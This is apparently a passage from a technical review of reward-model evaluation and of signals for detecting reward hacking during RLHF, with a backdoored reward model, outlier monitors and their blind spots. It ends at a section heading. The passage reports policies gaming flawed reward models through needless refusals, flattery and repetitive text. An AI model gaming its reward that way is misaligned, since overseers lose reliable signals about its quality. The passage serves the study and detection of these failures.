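Reward models are usually checked by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, and benchmarks measure this accuracy on a public set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the harder benchmarks, with 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% of the prompts came from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. In five of the areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

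Reward models with similar average scores can be very different. Malik and colleagues tested two that averaged 76.1% and 75.5% but scored 88.3% and 67.4% on Ties.

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark picked better answers to coding and maths problems, and Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation for RewardBench 2. They found that scores predicted the results of PPO less reliably. Policies could do much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model, even if the reward model scored highly. If a developer moves the reward model to a new base model, its benchmark score could therefore rise while the trained policy gets worse.

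The results of best-of-n sampling are probably easier to predict than those of PPO, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and the policy doesn't change. PPO also depends on the size of the score differences, and moves the policy towards responses that the benchmark may not contain. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), benchmark accuracy can be misleading when the training prompts or the policy's own responses differ greatly from those in the benchmark.

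Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do more harm than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which responses become more probable during training without a KL penalty. In their simplest case, each response has its own adjustable parameter, which changes at the rate

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

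Suppose that a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a useless one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.16. The excellent answer's parameter grows at a rate of 0.0084 and the mediocre answer's at 0.102, about 12 times as fast, so the policy may settle on mediocre answers for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0 would be less accurate but would help the policy, because the mediocre answer's parameter would no longer grow.

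Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on responses with a low enough starting probability have little effect within a limited training time. This threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the proof is compatible with the earlier result that a rare, overrated output can come to dominate a policy's outputs. When Shang and colleagues weighted ranking errors by the likely harm to a particular policy, the resulting measures usually predicted performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

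### Minimal pairs

Accuracy can also stay the same while a reward model's treatment of one feature reverses. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 held-out comparisons differ mainly in whether the response uses bold text, and that labellers chose the bold version in 20 of those 40. A model that always scores the bold version higher and a model that always scores it lower will each match the labellers on 20 of the 40, so their accuracy will be equal if they agree on the other 960.

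| | Old reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the other 960 pairs | 700 | 700 |
| Correct on the 40 bold-text pairs | 20 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Bold version scored higher | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Both models were right half the time, although the old one favoured bold text half the time and the new one always did. Even if labellers had chosen the plain version in all 40 pairs, the new model's accuracy would have been 70.0%, a two-point difference that is within the sampling error of a test this size.

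A developer can test the feature directly with a minimal pair, two responses that differ only in that feature, as in the bold-text experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The following steps use minimal pairs to compare two reward models.

1. Collect a few hundred responses like those the policy writes, and make a copy of each with only the feature changed. Deleting formatting marks, for example, removes bold text without altering a word.
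2. Score both versions with the old and the new reward model.
3. For each reward model, record how often the version with the feature wins, and by how much on average.
4. Divide the average margin by β and take the exponential. This gives roughly the factor by which optimisation would multiply the feature's odds.
5. Repeat the test on several copies of the old reward model trained with different seeds, to see how much the results vary anyway.

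The fourth step shows whether a change matters. If the average margin for bold text rises from 0.02 to 0.25 and β is 0.1, a policy that starts with bold text in 5% of its responses would end up using it in about 39% of them instead of 6%. With 200 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so detecting smaller shifts requires more pairs.

Some features are worth testing because they have caused trouble before, such as length, lists, flattery and agreement with a user's mistake. Others are worth testing because of a change in the data. If a new labelling guide favours more cautious medical answers, the developer should test the effect of disclaimers. It also helps to put both models' scores on a common scale, sort a large set of responses by how much their scores changed, and read those at each end.

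The main weakness of testing with paired responses is that someone has to think of each feature to test. If nobody suspects that the new reward model favours answers that open with a question, no pair will test for it. It is also hard to make pairs that differ only in a feature such as tone, because rewriting a response to sound warmer usually changes its length and content too.

A related test keeps the responses and changes the prompt. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired similar questions that have different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. A reward model should score each answer higher with its own question than with the other one. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA picked the right answer for a question only 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people and 50% for guessing.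 The same models were right 75.6% of the time on ordinary held-out comparisons.

Shen and colleagues then trained two policies, one with a standard reward model and one with a reward model that had also learned from such paired questions. On 500 questions, human raters preferred the second policy's answer 42% of the time and the first's 31%, and were unsure about the rest. The extra training had barely changed the reward models' ordinary accuracy, so the consistency test detected a difference that accuracy missed and that affected the policy. However, the comparison used only one training run per reward model.

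### Distances between reward functions

A reward distance condenses the difference between two reward models into one number, so nobody has to name a feature in advance. Reward distances standardise the scores before comparing them, because subtracting one model's raw scores from the other's can be misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying every reward by a positive constant can change the numbers greatly without changing how the rewards rank policies. Subtraction also misses the disagreement between two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs, which are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

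Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such distance, EPIC, for agents that act over many steps, such as simulated robots. A designer can add a bonus to each step equal to

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole run these bonuses cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. EPIC removes any such bonus by averaging over a fixed distribution of states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

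distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent in this sense, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores a finished response to a prompt, so the equivalent of this bonus is a constant for each prompt. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes this constant. A small example with two responses to each of two prompts shows that this step is essential.

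| Response | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, response A | 11 | 12 |
| Prompt 2, response B | 12 | 11 |

On both prompts, the models disagree about which response is better. Their raw scores still have a correlation of 0.98, which gives a distance of only 0.10, because both models give higher scores to the responses to the second prompt. After subtracting each model's average score for each prompt, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

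Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, here without a KL penalty. The policy that is best for one reward falls short of the best possible under the other by at most

16 × K × (size of the rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the fixed distribution covers what the two optimal policies do. If an event is 50 times as likely under either policy as in the fixed distribution, K is at least 50.

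The guarantee is weak for language models. Without a KL penalty, an optimal policy always gives the response with the highest reward. If that response had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the comparison set, K is at least a million, and the guarantee allows very large regret even when the distance is tiny. Giving every response an equal chance of appearing doesn't solve this, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens.

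Skalse and colleagues designed STARC, a family of distances, to give stronger guarantees. STARC uses the environment's rules for moving between states, so it can also ignore differences in reward that average out over the possible next states. It then rescales the rewards to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. This distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees that optimising one reward does little harm under the other, and a large distance means that serious harm is possible. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither guarantee under their definition of regret, which covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. In their experiments, STARC distances also followed worst-case regret more closely than EPIC did.

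For language, the rules for moving between states are simple, since writing a token adds it to the text. But there are again too many possible texts to calculate a distance over all of them. A developer can calculate one on a sample of responses, though the guarantees don't extend to responses outside that sample.

Both distances are also designed to ignore changes of scale, although doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Developers who use either distance should also compare the spread of each model's scores across responses to the same prompt.

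### Comparing the distributions of scores

Instead of comparing scores response by response, Wolf and colleagues compared the overall distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores. They rescaled each set to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This uses a measure of similarity between two scores that is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

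average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is 0 if they are the same, and it can detect differences that the mean and variance miss. For example, if half the scores in one set are −1 and half are 1, while in another set 10% are −3 and 90% are 1/3, both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the second has a small group of responses with very low scores. If the similarity between scores a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2), the squared MMD between the two sets is 0.28.

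Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together from one round to the next, which suggested that the reward model was becoming reliable. Within each round, the MMD fell at first but rose again at high KL divergence, most steeply in the first round. The two models' score distributions still differed in shape, including at the extremes, which the averages did not show.

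Wolf and colleagues made these measurements while the policy was training, but the same calculation can compare an old and a new reward model on a fixed set of responses before training starts. The MMD should be reported alongside a correlation, because it ignores which response received which score. If one model scores three responses −1, 0 and 1 and the other scores them 1, 0 and −1, the MMD is zero even though the rankings are opposite.

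The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is an older and simpler way to compare two distributions. At each possible threshold, it compares the share of each set at or below that threshold, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example above, the largest gap is 0.5, because all of the second set but only half of the first is at or below 1/3. With 1,000 independent scores in each set, a gap above about 0.06 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

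That limit shrinks as samples grow, to 0.006 with 100,000 scores in each set. The test will then flag differences too small to matter, so developers should look at the size of the gap as well as its significance. The test is also poor at finding rare problems. If 0.1% of responses move from ordinary scores to extremely high ones, the largest gap is about 0.001, and detecting it would take nearly four million scores per set. The theory of rare, overrated outputs suggests that a change this small can determine the final policy.

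The distribution of scores can change without anything being wrong. Scores may rise because training has improved the responses, as intended, or because users have started asking easier questions. So a change is a reason to have people label a sample of the responses.

### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

An out-of-distribution test is meant to identify inputs unlike the reward model's training data, for which its scores may be unreliable. The test is useful only if unfamiliar inputs lower the model's accuracy. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured this effect with a small reward model trained on English summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

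| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts, and also made the model more overconfident. This is probably because both responses share the prompt, so an unfamiliar prompt may shift both scores by a similar amount without changing which response scores higher. This suggests that developers should watch for new kinds of response more closely than for new kinds of prompt.

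LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, but when they changed many, confidence fell too. The reward model's confidence was therefore most misleading on slightly unfamiliar responses, which a policy would produce as it moved gradually away from its starting point. However, translation and random word changes don't closely resemble the changes a policy makes, and the study used one reward model and one task.

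To detect unfamiliar pairs, they used an energy score, calculated from the two reward scores as

−ln(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Higher energy is supposed to mean less familiar text. When both the prompt and responses were translated, a translated pair had higher energy than an untranslated one about 77% of the time (chance is 50%). This fell to 73% when only the responses were translated and 63% when only the prompts were. At a threshold set for a 95% true-positive rate, the false-positive rate was at least 60% in every case, which is too high for the test to be useful on its own.

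The formula gives lower energy to higher scores, which is a more serious problem for detecting policy shift. Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, and scores of 5 and 4 give −5.3. As a policy learns to earn higher scores, its responses will look more familiar by this measure, even if they have become very unlike the training data.

### Auditing the comparisons

If a test shows that a reward model has started to favour some feature, developers can use influence functions, a standard statistical tool, to look for the comparisons that caused it. Influence functions estimate how much a fitted quantity would change if one training example were removed. The calculation combines how strongly the example pulls on the model's parameters with how tightly the rest of the data constrains them.

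Suppose the only evidence about bold text is ten comparisons between otherwise equal responses, and the bold response won eight. The Bradley-Terry fit gives bold text a bonus of ln(8/2), or 1.39. Removing one win would reduce the bonus by 0.13, and the influence estimate is also about 0.13. Removing one loss would raise it by 0.69, but the estimate is 0.50. So the method correctly ranks the surprising loss as more influential, but underestimates its effect. In a reward model with billions of parameters, the calculation needs further approximations. The method is therefore best for listing comparisons that may be influential, which developers can check by refitting the model without them, as Huang and colleagues did with leaderboard votes.

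A different audit measures what a reward model learned from a whole dataset. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two public reward models, one of which had also been trained on HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark each conversation in that dataset for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted the equation

score = constant for the prompt + sum of (weight × feature) + error

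A feature's weight is the number of points the feature adds when the other marked features stay the same. Training on HH-RLHF raised the weight on harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and reduced the weight on eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The method covers many features at once and needs no specially written pairs. But someone has to list the features, and omitting one can distort the weights of others that tend to occur with it.

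Revel and colleagues also counted the pairs on which the ranking changed.

| Ranking before and after training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |

Accuracy rose from 57% to 74% overall, but the model got worse on 8% of pairs. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs. GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the human label on most of the pairs the reward model still got wrong, so many of those labels may be ambiguous or mistaken.

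Developers can look for bad labels more directly by scoring both responses with an independent reward model and checking whether the preferred response scores higher. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five public preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of them, the scores matched only 70 to 80% of the labels. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about as often, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

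The agreement rate could still be useful for comparing batches. If it fell from 78% in one weekly batch of 1,000 comparisons to 70% in the next, the drop would probably not be due to chance. The cause might be new labellers, new instructions or harder prompts, and someone would have to read the comparisons to find out. A bias that the labels share with the independent model would not lower the rate.

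Filtering the data this way can introduce another change. Djuhera and colleagues combined the five datasets and kept only pairs with a good prompt, a label the independent model agreed with, and a chosen response it scored fairly highly. A Llama policy trained with DPO on the result did slightly better on average than one trained on the best original dataset, but worse at following instructions and writing code. The filters had removed a disproportionate number of prompts asking for information or reasoning. Adding back about 20,000 pairs, chosen partly by task, fixed this and raised the average further.

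### Looking inside the reward model

These tests all use a reward model's scores or its training data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a response. A single activation usually mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes each more likely to represent a single concept.

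The researchers took response pairs that four reward models ranked correctly and altered them until the ranking flipped. In one method, they used GPT-4o to reword the parts of each response that most affected the score, while trying to keep the meaning. In another, they added a warning to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. They also tested a reward model with a planted backdoor that reversed its rankings whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. They then checked whether a small classifier could tell original pairs from altered ones using the differences between the two responses' features.

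| Alteration of HH-RLHF pairs | Accuracy with raw activations | Accuracy with sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 51–56% | 92–95% |
| Added sentences | 69–79% | 94–98% |
| Backdoor trigger (one model) | 54% | 93% |

The improvement on reworded pairs is notable because the classifier did little better than guessing when it used raw activations. The improvement was smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, where accuracy on reworded pairs rose from 68–82% to 79–96%. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on HH-RLHF, which may partly explain the difference.

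These figures probably overstate how well the method would find an unknown fault. In the main tests, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of alteration and each dataset, so its training data already included examples of the alteration it had to detect. GPT-4o wrote the reworded responses, and the classifier may have partly learned to recognise its style. The added warnings are also a doubtful test, since a person might reasonably prefer a response without a notice calling it misleading.

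Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if unstable pairs were rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 pairs are unstable and the classifier is right about 95% of both kinds. It would flag 950 unstable pairs and 4,950 stable ones, so only about one in six flagged pairs would be unstable. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs people should read, but not for rejecting a reward model automatically.

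## Warning signals computed during policy optimisation

Tests run before training can't cover responses that the policy hasn't written yet. During training, developers can see those responses, their scores, and the activations inside the policy and the reward model. Any warning has to come from these, because developers have no gold reward to show whether quality is still improving.

A useful alarm goes off early, and only in runs where reward hacking follows. Lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the onset of reward hacking, as defined by a stated threshold. A false alarm is one that no reward hacking follows. Most of the evidence for the signals below does not establish lead time or false alarm rates, and shows only that a signal and reward hacking tend to rise together.

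### What every run already logs

Training software normally records four averages at each step.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Innocent reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | Average the reward model's scores | The responses are better |
| KL divergence | Average the log probability ratio used in the KL penalty | Learning anything moves the policy |
| Response length | Count the tokens | The prompts call for more detail |
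| Entropy | Average −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token | The policy has settled on good answers |

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. With only two possible tokens, it is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely and 0.06 nats when one has a probability of 99%.

The mean proxy reward rises in both good and bad runs. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model and one of their own design, and checked the results with a gold model. The proxy reward rose with both. The gold reward kept rising with their design but fell late in training with the ordinary one, so a developer without the gold model would have thought both runs were successful. The mean also hides how the gain is spread across responses. A half-point rise could mean that every response improved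 by half a point, or that a tenth of them gained five points by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

A higher KL divergence from the reference policy does not necessarily mean a worse policy. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained some policies with a frozen reward model and others with one that they kept updating. The policies trained with the updated model moved further from the reference policy but also won more comparisons, so a fixed KL limit could have stopped the better runs first. The paper averages KL over tokens, so its values have to be multiplied by response length before they are compared with totals for whole responses. For example, 0.05 nats per token comes to 15 nats for a 300-token response.

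Response length can reveal one common fault but misses others. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a penalty on long responses. Training became more stable, but the policies' win rates still fell somewhat in the later stages. The researchers attribute this to faults that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution, since a needless refusal can be short. These comparisons didn't measure lead time or false alarms for any of the four averages. The averages are still worth watching because they are easy to compute and a sudden change is a reason to read some responses.

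### Outliers in a compressed representation

InfoRM, a reward model that Miao and colleagues designed in 2024, makes it easier to see when responses become unusual. An ordinary reward model turns a response into thousands of numbers and computes the score from them. InfoRM first compresses them into a short list, which has 128 entries in its best setting. For each entry, the network outputs a mean and a spread, then draws a random value from the distribution they define. A small second network computes the score from the drawn values.

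Training fits the recorded preferences as usual but adds a charge for each position:

½ × (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is zero when a position's mean m is 0 and its spread s is 1, which makes the position pure noise. A mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 give a penalty of 2.3, or 0.23 after multiplying by 0.1, the weight that worked best. This technique, called an information bottleneck, therefore keeps information about the response only if it improves the prediction of labellers' choices enough to offset the penalty. In principle, it also keeps features that predict the labels for the wrong reason, as length can, but policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained against an ordinary reward model.

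The Cluster Separation Index measures how far the policy's responses have moved away from the starting model's in this compressed space.

1. Have the starting model and the current policy answer the same test prompts, and run all the responses through InfoRM.
2. Group the policy's responses with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without being told how many to expect.
3. Find the centre of each cluster and its distance from the nearest response by the starting model.
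4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

If all 1,000 of a policy's responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 1,000 × 0.2, or 200. If 100 of them break away to form a cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 6, or 780. The value depends on the number of prompts and the InfoRM model used, so it is only comparable between steps measured in the same way.

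DBSCAN leaves isolated points out of its clusters, but the published pseudocode groups them all into one extra cluster. If these outliers are scattered in opposite directions, their centre could be close to the ordinary responses, and they would then add little to the index. The index should work best when reward-hacked responses resemble each other.

In a run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on helpfulness prompts and stayed high. It remained much lower in a run against InfoRM. Miao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 16 datasets, and each time the jump coincided with a visible group of outliers.

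This is almost true by construction, since the index measures outliers. The evidence linking outliers to reward hacking comes from GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 labelled responses as overoptimised if they were excessively cautious, ignored the request or contained repetitive, meaningless text, and most of the responses it labelled this way were outliers. The criteria did not include subtler faults, such as mild flattery, so these tests don't show whether those would produce outliers too.

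The method works only in InfoRM's compressed space. In an ordinary reward model, responses were more spread out, and outliers were often normal responses. Developers can still train against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only for monitoring, as in the run where the index jumped. This requires training a second reward model and generating test responses throughout the run. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitoring involves some delay.

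They also propose a rule for stopping training automatically, but report no run that used it. Training stops when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. If earlier changes averaged 20, a change of more than 200 would stop the run. The rule ignores the direction of the change, so a large fall would also stop training. A steady climb would never trigger the rule. False alarms are more likely near the start, when the average is based on very few changes. The evidence for the index is a correlation, with no measured lead time or false-alarm rate.

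### Counting the outliers

The same group later replaced the clusters with a standard test for outliers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures each response's Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's responses, again in InfoRM's compressed space. This distance accounts for how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated, a response one unit from the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 10 if it lies along the second.

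If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. Each response then gets a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting model would be at least as far out. The alarm signal is the share of the policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. In two dimensions, for example, these are the responses at a distance of more than about 3.03.

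This measure should flag about 1% of an unchanged policy's responses, which gives it a natural baseline that the Cluster Separation Index lacks. But the true baseline may be higher, because Miao and colleagues drop the starting model's most extreme responses to make the rest look more normal. This narrows the reference group, so ordinary responses look more unusual.

The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. During training against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply, while GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the starting model fell in the later stages. Mahalanobis distances clearly separated normal responses from reward-hacked ones, whereas ordinary distances for the two groups overlapped heavily. These main results are again correlations, and they give no lead time. The paper also analyses the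 measure's reliability and its use for stopping training early.

Miao and colleagues then subtracted the distance from the reward to penalise unusual responses. On Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained with InfoRM and a KL penalty on 57% of helpfulness prompts, and preferred the latter on 13%. The margin was smaller on harmlessness prompts, at 30% to 24%. The share of outliers stayed low throughout, which they count as further evidence of success, but GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence. A signal used as part of the reward is no longer an independent check, because training pushes it down whether or not the responses improve.

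### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can also train several ordinary reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, score every response with all of them, and track the variance of the scores. The scores should agree for responses like those in the training data and diverge where the data provided little guidance, so rising variance suggests that the policy is producing responses unlike those in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this disagreement grow as they trained a policy against one of their reward models.

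*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used five reward models and tested three ways of combining their scores into one reward. The table shows each method applied to two made-up responses.

| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Taking the mean gives the responses equal scores, although the second response's score comes largely from one model that scored it very highly. The other two methods give that response a lower score.

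The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons in some runs to imitate disagreement between labellers. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented overoptimisation, with or without the wrong labels. Using the mean score did not prevent it when labels were wrong. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

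Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both cautious methods reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably limited the gains. Penalising disagreement also helped in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2.

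This is good evidence that disagreement works as a penalty, but weaker evidence that it works as a warning signal. The main experiments measured how much gold reward each method reached, but not how many steps earlier the variance rose or how often it rose in a healthy run.

There is also a kind of error that variance can't detect. Each model's score can be written as

true reward + error shared by all the models + error specific to this model

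An error shared by all five reward models shifts their scores for a response equally, so it adds nothing to the variance between those scores. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 1 across responses, and each model also has an independent error with a variance of 0.25. The disagreement between models reflects only the 0.25, however large the shared error becomes. Averaging the five scores reduces the variance from the independent errors to 0.05 but leaves the variance from the shared error at 1.

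Five reward models trained on data that favour bold text would probably all learn to favour it, and their agreement would look reassuring. Randomly wrong labels, which favour no feature in particular, are an easier case. A shared preference for length probably explains why averaging five models did not keep summaries short in *Helping or Herding?*

Disagreement between the reward models can also be a false alarm. Their scores may vary as much for an unusual but excellent response as for a bad one, and a penalty on variance would discourage the policy from writing the excellent one.

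### Energy loss inside the policy

Some signals come from the policy's own activations and need no extra reward models during training. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers and returns another. Miao and colleagues define a layer's energy loss as

sum of the absolute values going in − sum of the absolute values coming out

The signal is the energy loss in the final layer, averaged over the tokens in a response. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values entering the layer minus the sum of the absolute values leaving it, and has nothing to do with electricity use. If the numbers 1, −2 and 3 go in and 1, −1 and 2 come out, the energy loss is 6 − 4, or 2.

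The paper measured energy loss in Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on dialogue and summarisation. Energy loss rose gradually in every PPO run and was higher in reward-hacked responses than in normal ones. Earlier layers gave less consistent results. Because energy loss also rises in normal responses, a rise alone isn't enough to signal reward hacking. The paper links reward hacking to an "excessive" increase but sets no threshold.

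GPT-4 identified the reward-hacked dialogue responses, and two experts agreed with it on 97.5% of 200 cases. GPT-4 couldn't identify reward-hacked summaries precisely enough, so InfoRM labelled them instead, and the experts agreed with its labels on 95% of another 200 cases. The evaluation on summaries therefore partly compares one of the group's signals with another. Agreement rates also combine missed cases with false alarms. If 5% of the responses were reward-hacked, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the experts 95% of the time.

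The paper offers a theoretical reason to expect the pattern. It argues that reward hacking makes responses depend less on the prompt, and derives an upper limit on how much information a response can share with its prompt. Apart from constants, the limit is the average of

(energy loss + α)²

where α is the average energy coming out of the layer minus the average going in. But −α is then simply the average energy loss, so the expression is the variance of the energy loss across inputs. It doesn't depend on how high the average is. Miao and colleagues accept that for responses with an energy loss above −α, the effect on relevance is an open question, and reward-hacked responses are likely to be in that range.

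A second theorem gives a limit on how relevant responses can be that falls as the energy coming out of the layer falls, which matches the paper's observations during training. But a lower limit doesn't mean that the responses have become less relevant. The paper's direct comparison of how predictable each response was with and without its prompt is more convincing. In all three models tested, responses with very high energy loss depended less on the prompt.

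They also used the signal as a penalty, subtracting from the reward a multiple of the difference between the policy's energy loss and the starting model's on the same prompt. On general instructions, human judges preferred the resulting Llama3-8B policy 49% of the time and one trained with a KL penalty 19% of the time. The penalty clearly helped, but the only evidence that the signal works as an alarm is a correlation. The tests don't establish its lead time or its false-alarm rate at any threshold.

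### Hidden states as a signal and as an input

Energy loss reduces a layer's activations to a single number, whereas *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses the activations themselves, known as hidden states. Huang and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and sorted a policy's responses by hand into overoptimised and normal, with eight of each per prompt. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over the tokens of each response, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of these averages. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

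| Pair of responses | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both overoptimised | 0.67 |
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

The two groups clearly differ on average, but the averages don't show how much individual responses overlap, so they can't give a false-alarm rate. The measurement also doesn't show when the difference appeared. Part of the difference may be visible in the text itself. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model had learned to favour apologies and the policy apologised constantly. Responses full of apologies would have similar hidden states, but anyone reading them would also notice the apologies.

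A developer could compare new responses with labelled examples of overoptimised and normal ones, but would first need to find some overoptimised responses. The examples would also go out of date as the policy changed during training. Huang and colleagues ran the same text through a policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240, and found that its hidden states differed substantially between steps.

The R2M method uses this sensitivity to keep the reward model up to date with the policy. An added attention module picks out relevant information from the policy's hidden states and mixes it into the reward model's own summary of the response. The share of added information starts at zero and grows during training. After each policy update, the reward model rescores each group of responses using the latest hidden states. The highest-scoring response in each group is then labelled as better than the lowest-scoring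 one, which gives a new comparison. These comparisons, along with an extra training term that spreads the scores apart, update only the attention module and the final scoring layer.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own scores, without hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
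| R2M | 34.5% |

Training with noise in place of the hidden states produced a worse policy than training with the frozen reward model, so the hidden states must supply useful information. Retraining the scoring layer accounts for a little under half of R2M's gain.

R2M's reward model learns from its own scores, and its accuracy on UltraFeedback's held-out comparisons reached 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the frozen model. This improvement is surprising because such updates can strengthen the model's errors. If it overrates apologies, for example, an apologetic response may get the highest score and become the preferred example in the next update. The held-out comparisons come from a fixed dataset, however, and may contain few examples of whatever the policy has learned to exploit. Testing for such exploitation would require fresh human labels on the policy's latest responses.

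## Tests of detectors on runs where the onset is known

Measuring a detector's lead time requires knowing when the reward hacking began. Experimenters can make the onset known by planting a flaw in the reward, or by using tasks where a program can check each answer. They have used such runs to test how well detectors locate an onset afterwards from the complete records, raise an alarm while a run is under way, and forecast an onset before it arrives. Locating an onset afterwards is the easiest, because the obvious hacking at the end of the records shows what to look for near the beginning.

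### A judge with a planted bias

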